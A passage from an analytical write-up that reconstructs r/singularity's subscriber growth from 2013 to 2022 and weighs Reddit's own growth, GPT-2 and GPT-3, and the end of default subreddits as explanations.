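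Less is known about r/singularity's own ties. By April 2024 its sidebar linked to r/Singularitarianism and to an FAQ on the technological singularity, and included a statement that people ought to take deliberate action to make sure the singularity benefits humanity. That statement is close to the definition of a singularitarian and goes well beyond the forum's neutral one-line description. The sidebar text is undated, so this may not have been the forum's position in its first decade. There is also no count of the members or moderators r/singularity shared with the other forums before 2022. The student project found that the most active contributors of 2023 and 2024 often moved between r/ChatGPT and both r/singularity and r/Futurology, but r/ChatGPT didn't exist in the earlier period.

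### Rebuilding the membership curve

The Hive Index lists how many members r/singularity gained in most years since 2013. The table estimates the total at the end of each year by adding these gains to the count from early 2014, which it rounds to 18,000 and treats as the total for the end of 2013. Since the forum was gaining about 500 subscribers a month, this probably makes every total about a thousand too high.

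| Year | Subscribers gained | Estimated total at year's end | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 80% |
| 2014 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 33% |
| 2015 | 5,000 | 29,000 | 21% |
| 2016 | 5,000 | 34,000 | 17% |
| 2017 | 5,000 | 39,000 | 15% |
| 2018 | 8,000 | 47,000 | 21% |
| 2019 | 17,000 | 64,000 | 36% |
| 2020 | 33,000 | 97,000 | 52% |
| 2021 | 42,000 | 139,000 | 43% |

Subtracting the 8,000 gained in 2013 leaves about 10,000 subscribers at the start of that year. That is an average gain of 2,000 a year over the five years since the forum's founding, but no dated count shows when they joined. Most of them probably joined towards the end, when Reddit itself was much larger. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Reddit* records that the site's page views doubled in the year to January 2012, reaching two billion a month.

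From 2015 to 2017 the forum gained the same number of people each year, so its growth rate fell. The yearly gain then rose from 5,000 to 42,000 in four years. Growth averaged 21 per cent a year over the four years to the end of 2017 and 37 per cent a year over the next four.

The forum's page showed 2,264,966 subscribers in late April 2024, which allows a partial check of the earlier totals. Adding the Hive Index's 1.6 million for 2023 and just under a third of its 1.8 million for 2024 to the starting figure of 139,000 gives about 2.3 million. The two figures agree well, but rounding could hide an error as large as 50,000 in the earlier totals. No dated count from between 2014 and 2022 has turned up to check the totals for those years.

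### What might explain the rise after 2018

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and the much more capable GPT-3 in mid-2020. Both could write fluent text on almost any subject. r/singularity's yearly gain in members roughly doubled in each of those years. The models may have contributed, but the gain had already risen by 60 per cent in 2018, before either appeared, and yearly figures can't show whether people joined in the weeks after an announcement. Monthly counts could settle this, particularly alongside counts for r/MachineLearning and r/artificial, but none have been found for these years.

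Reddit's own growth would have brought r/singularity new members even if interest in AI had not risen. The site and the forum had already grown roughly together in the forum's earlier years. Timelines Wiki lists 37 billion Reddit page views for 2012, 56 billion for 2013 and 71 billion for 2014, increases of 51 and 27 per cent, while r/singularity grew by 80 and 33 per cent.

According to one widely repeated set of figures, Reddit's monthly users rose from 331 million in 2018 to 430 million in 2019, 619 million in 2020 and 861 million in 2021. Those annual increases of 30, 44 and 39 per cent are close to r/singularity's 36, 52 and 43 per cent. If the forum had only kept pace with Reddit from the end of 2018, it would have had about 122,000 subscribers by the end of 2021, compared with an estimated 139,000. On these figures, Reddit's growth could account for about four-fifths of the forum's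 gain. However, the totals for 2020 and 2021 are weak evidence because they seem to come from multiplying the 2019 figure by an assumed growth rate.

A change in how people joined subreddits may also have helped. According to Mythos, a small reference site, Reddit stopped choosing default subreddits in May 2017, which gave smaller forums more attention. The upturn on r/singularity began the following year, which fits this explanation, but other small forums should have benefited too.

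The transhumanist forums allow a rough test of these general explanations. In early 2014, r/Transhuman and r/transhumanism had 23,533 subscribers between them. A copy of r/Transhuman's page from 2023 or later shows 28,035, and Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, from when r/singularity had reached 3.8 million, gives 97,789 for r/transhumanism. Together they had grown a little more than fivefold. r/singularity had already grown nearly eightfold by the end of 2021, so it must have outpaced them even if all their growth came before ChatGPT.

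Reddit's growth and the end of the default system presumably helped all three forums, so something else probably favoured r/singularity. Interest in AI is an obvious possible cause, but neglect of the other forums is another. The events listed in r/Transhuman's sidebar stopped in March 2019, and nobody had updated the list years later. Much of r/singularity's rise could have come from Reddit's expansion, and the only evidence that GPT-2 or GPT-3 added to it is that the dates coincide.

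The Hive Index has no figure for 2022, the year when AI image generators became popular and, in late November, ChatGPT appeared. Counting back from the index's current total of about 4.0 million, the forum had at most 185,000 subscribers at the end of 2022, after allowing for rounding. It would then have gained no more than about 46,000 that year, unless the 2023 figure of 1.6 million includes some of the growth from 2022. The 2023 figure is more than eleven times the number of subscribers the forum had gathered in its first fourteen years.
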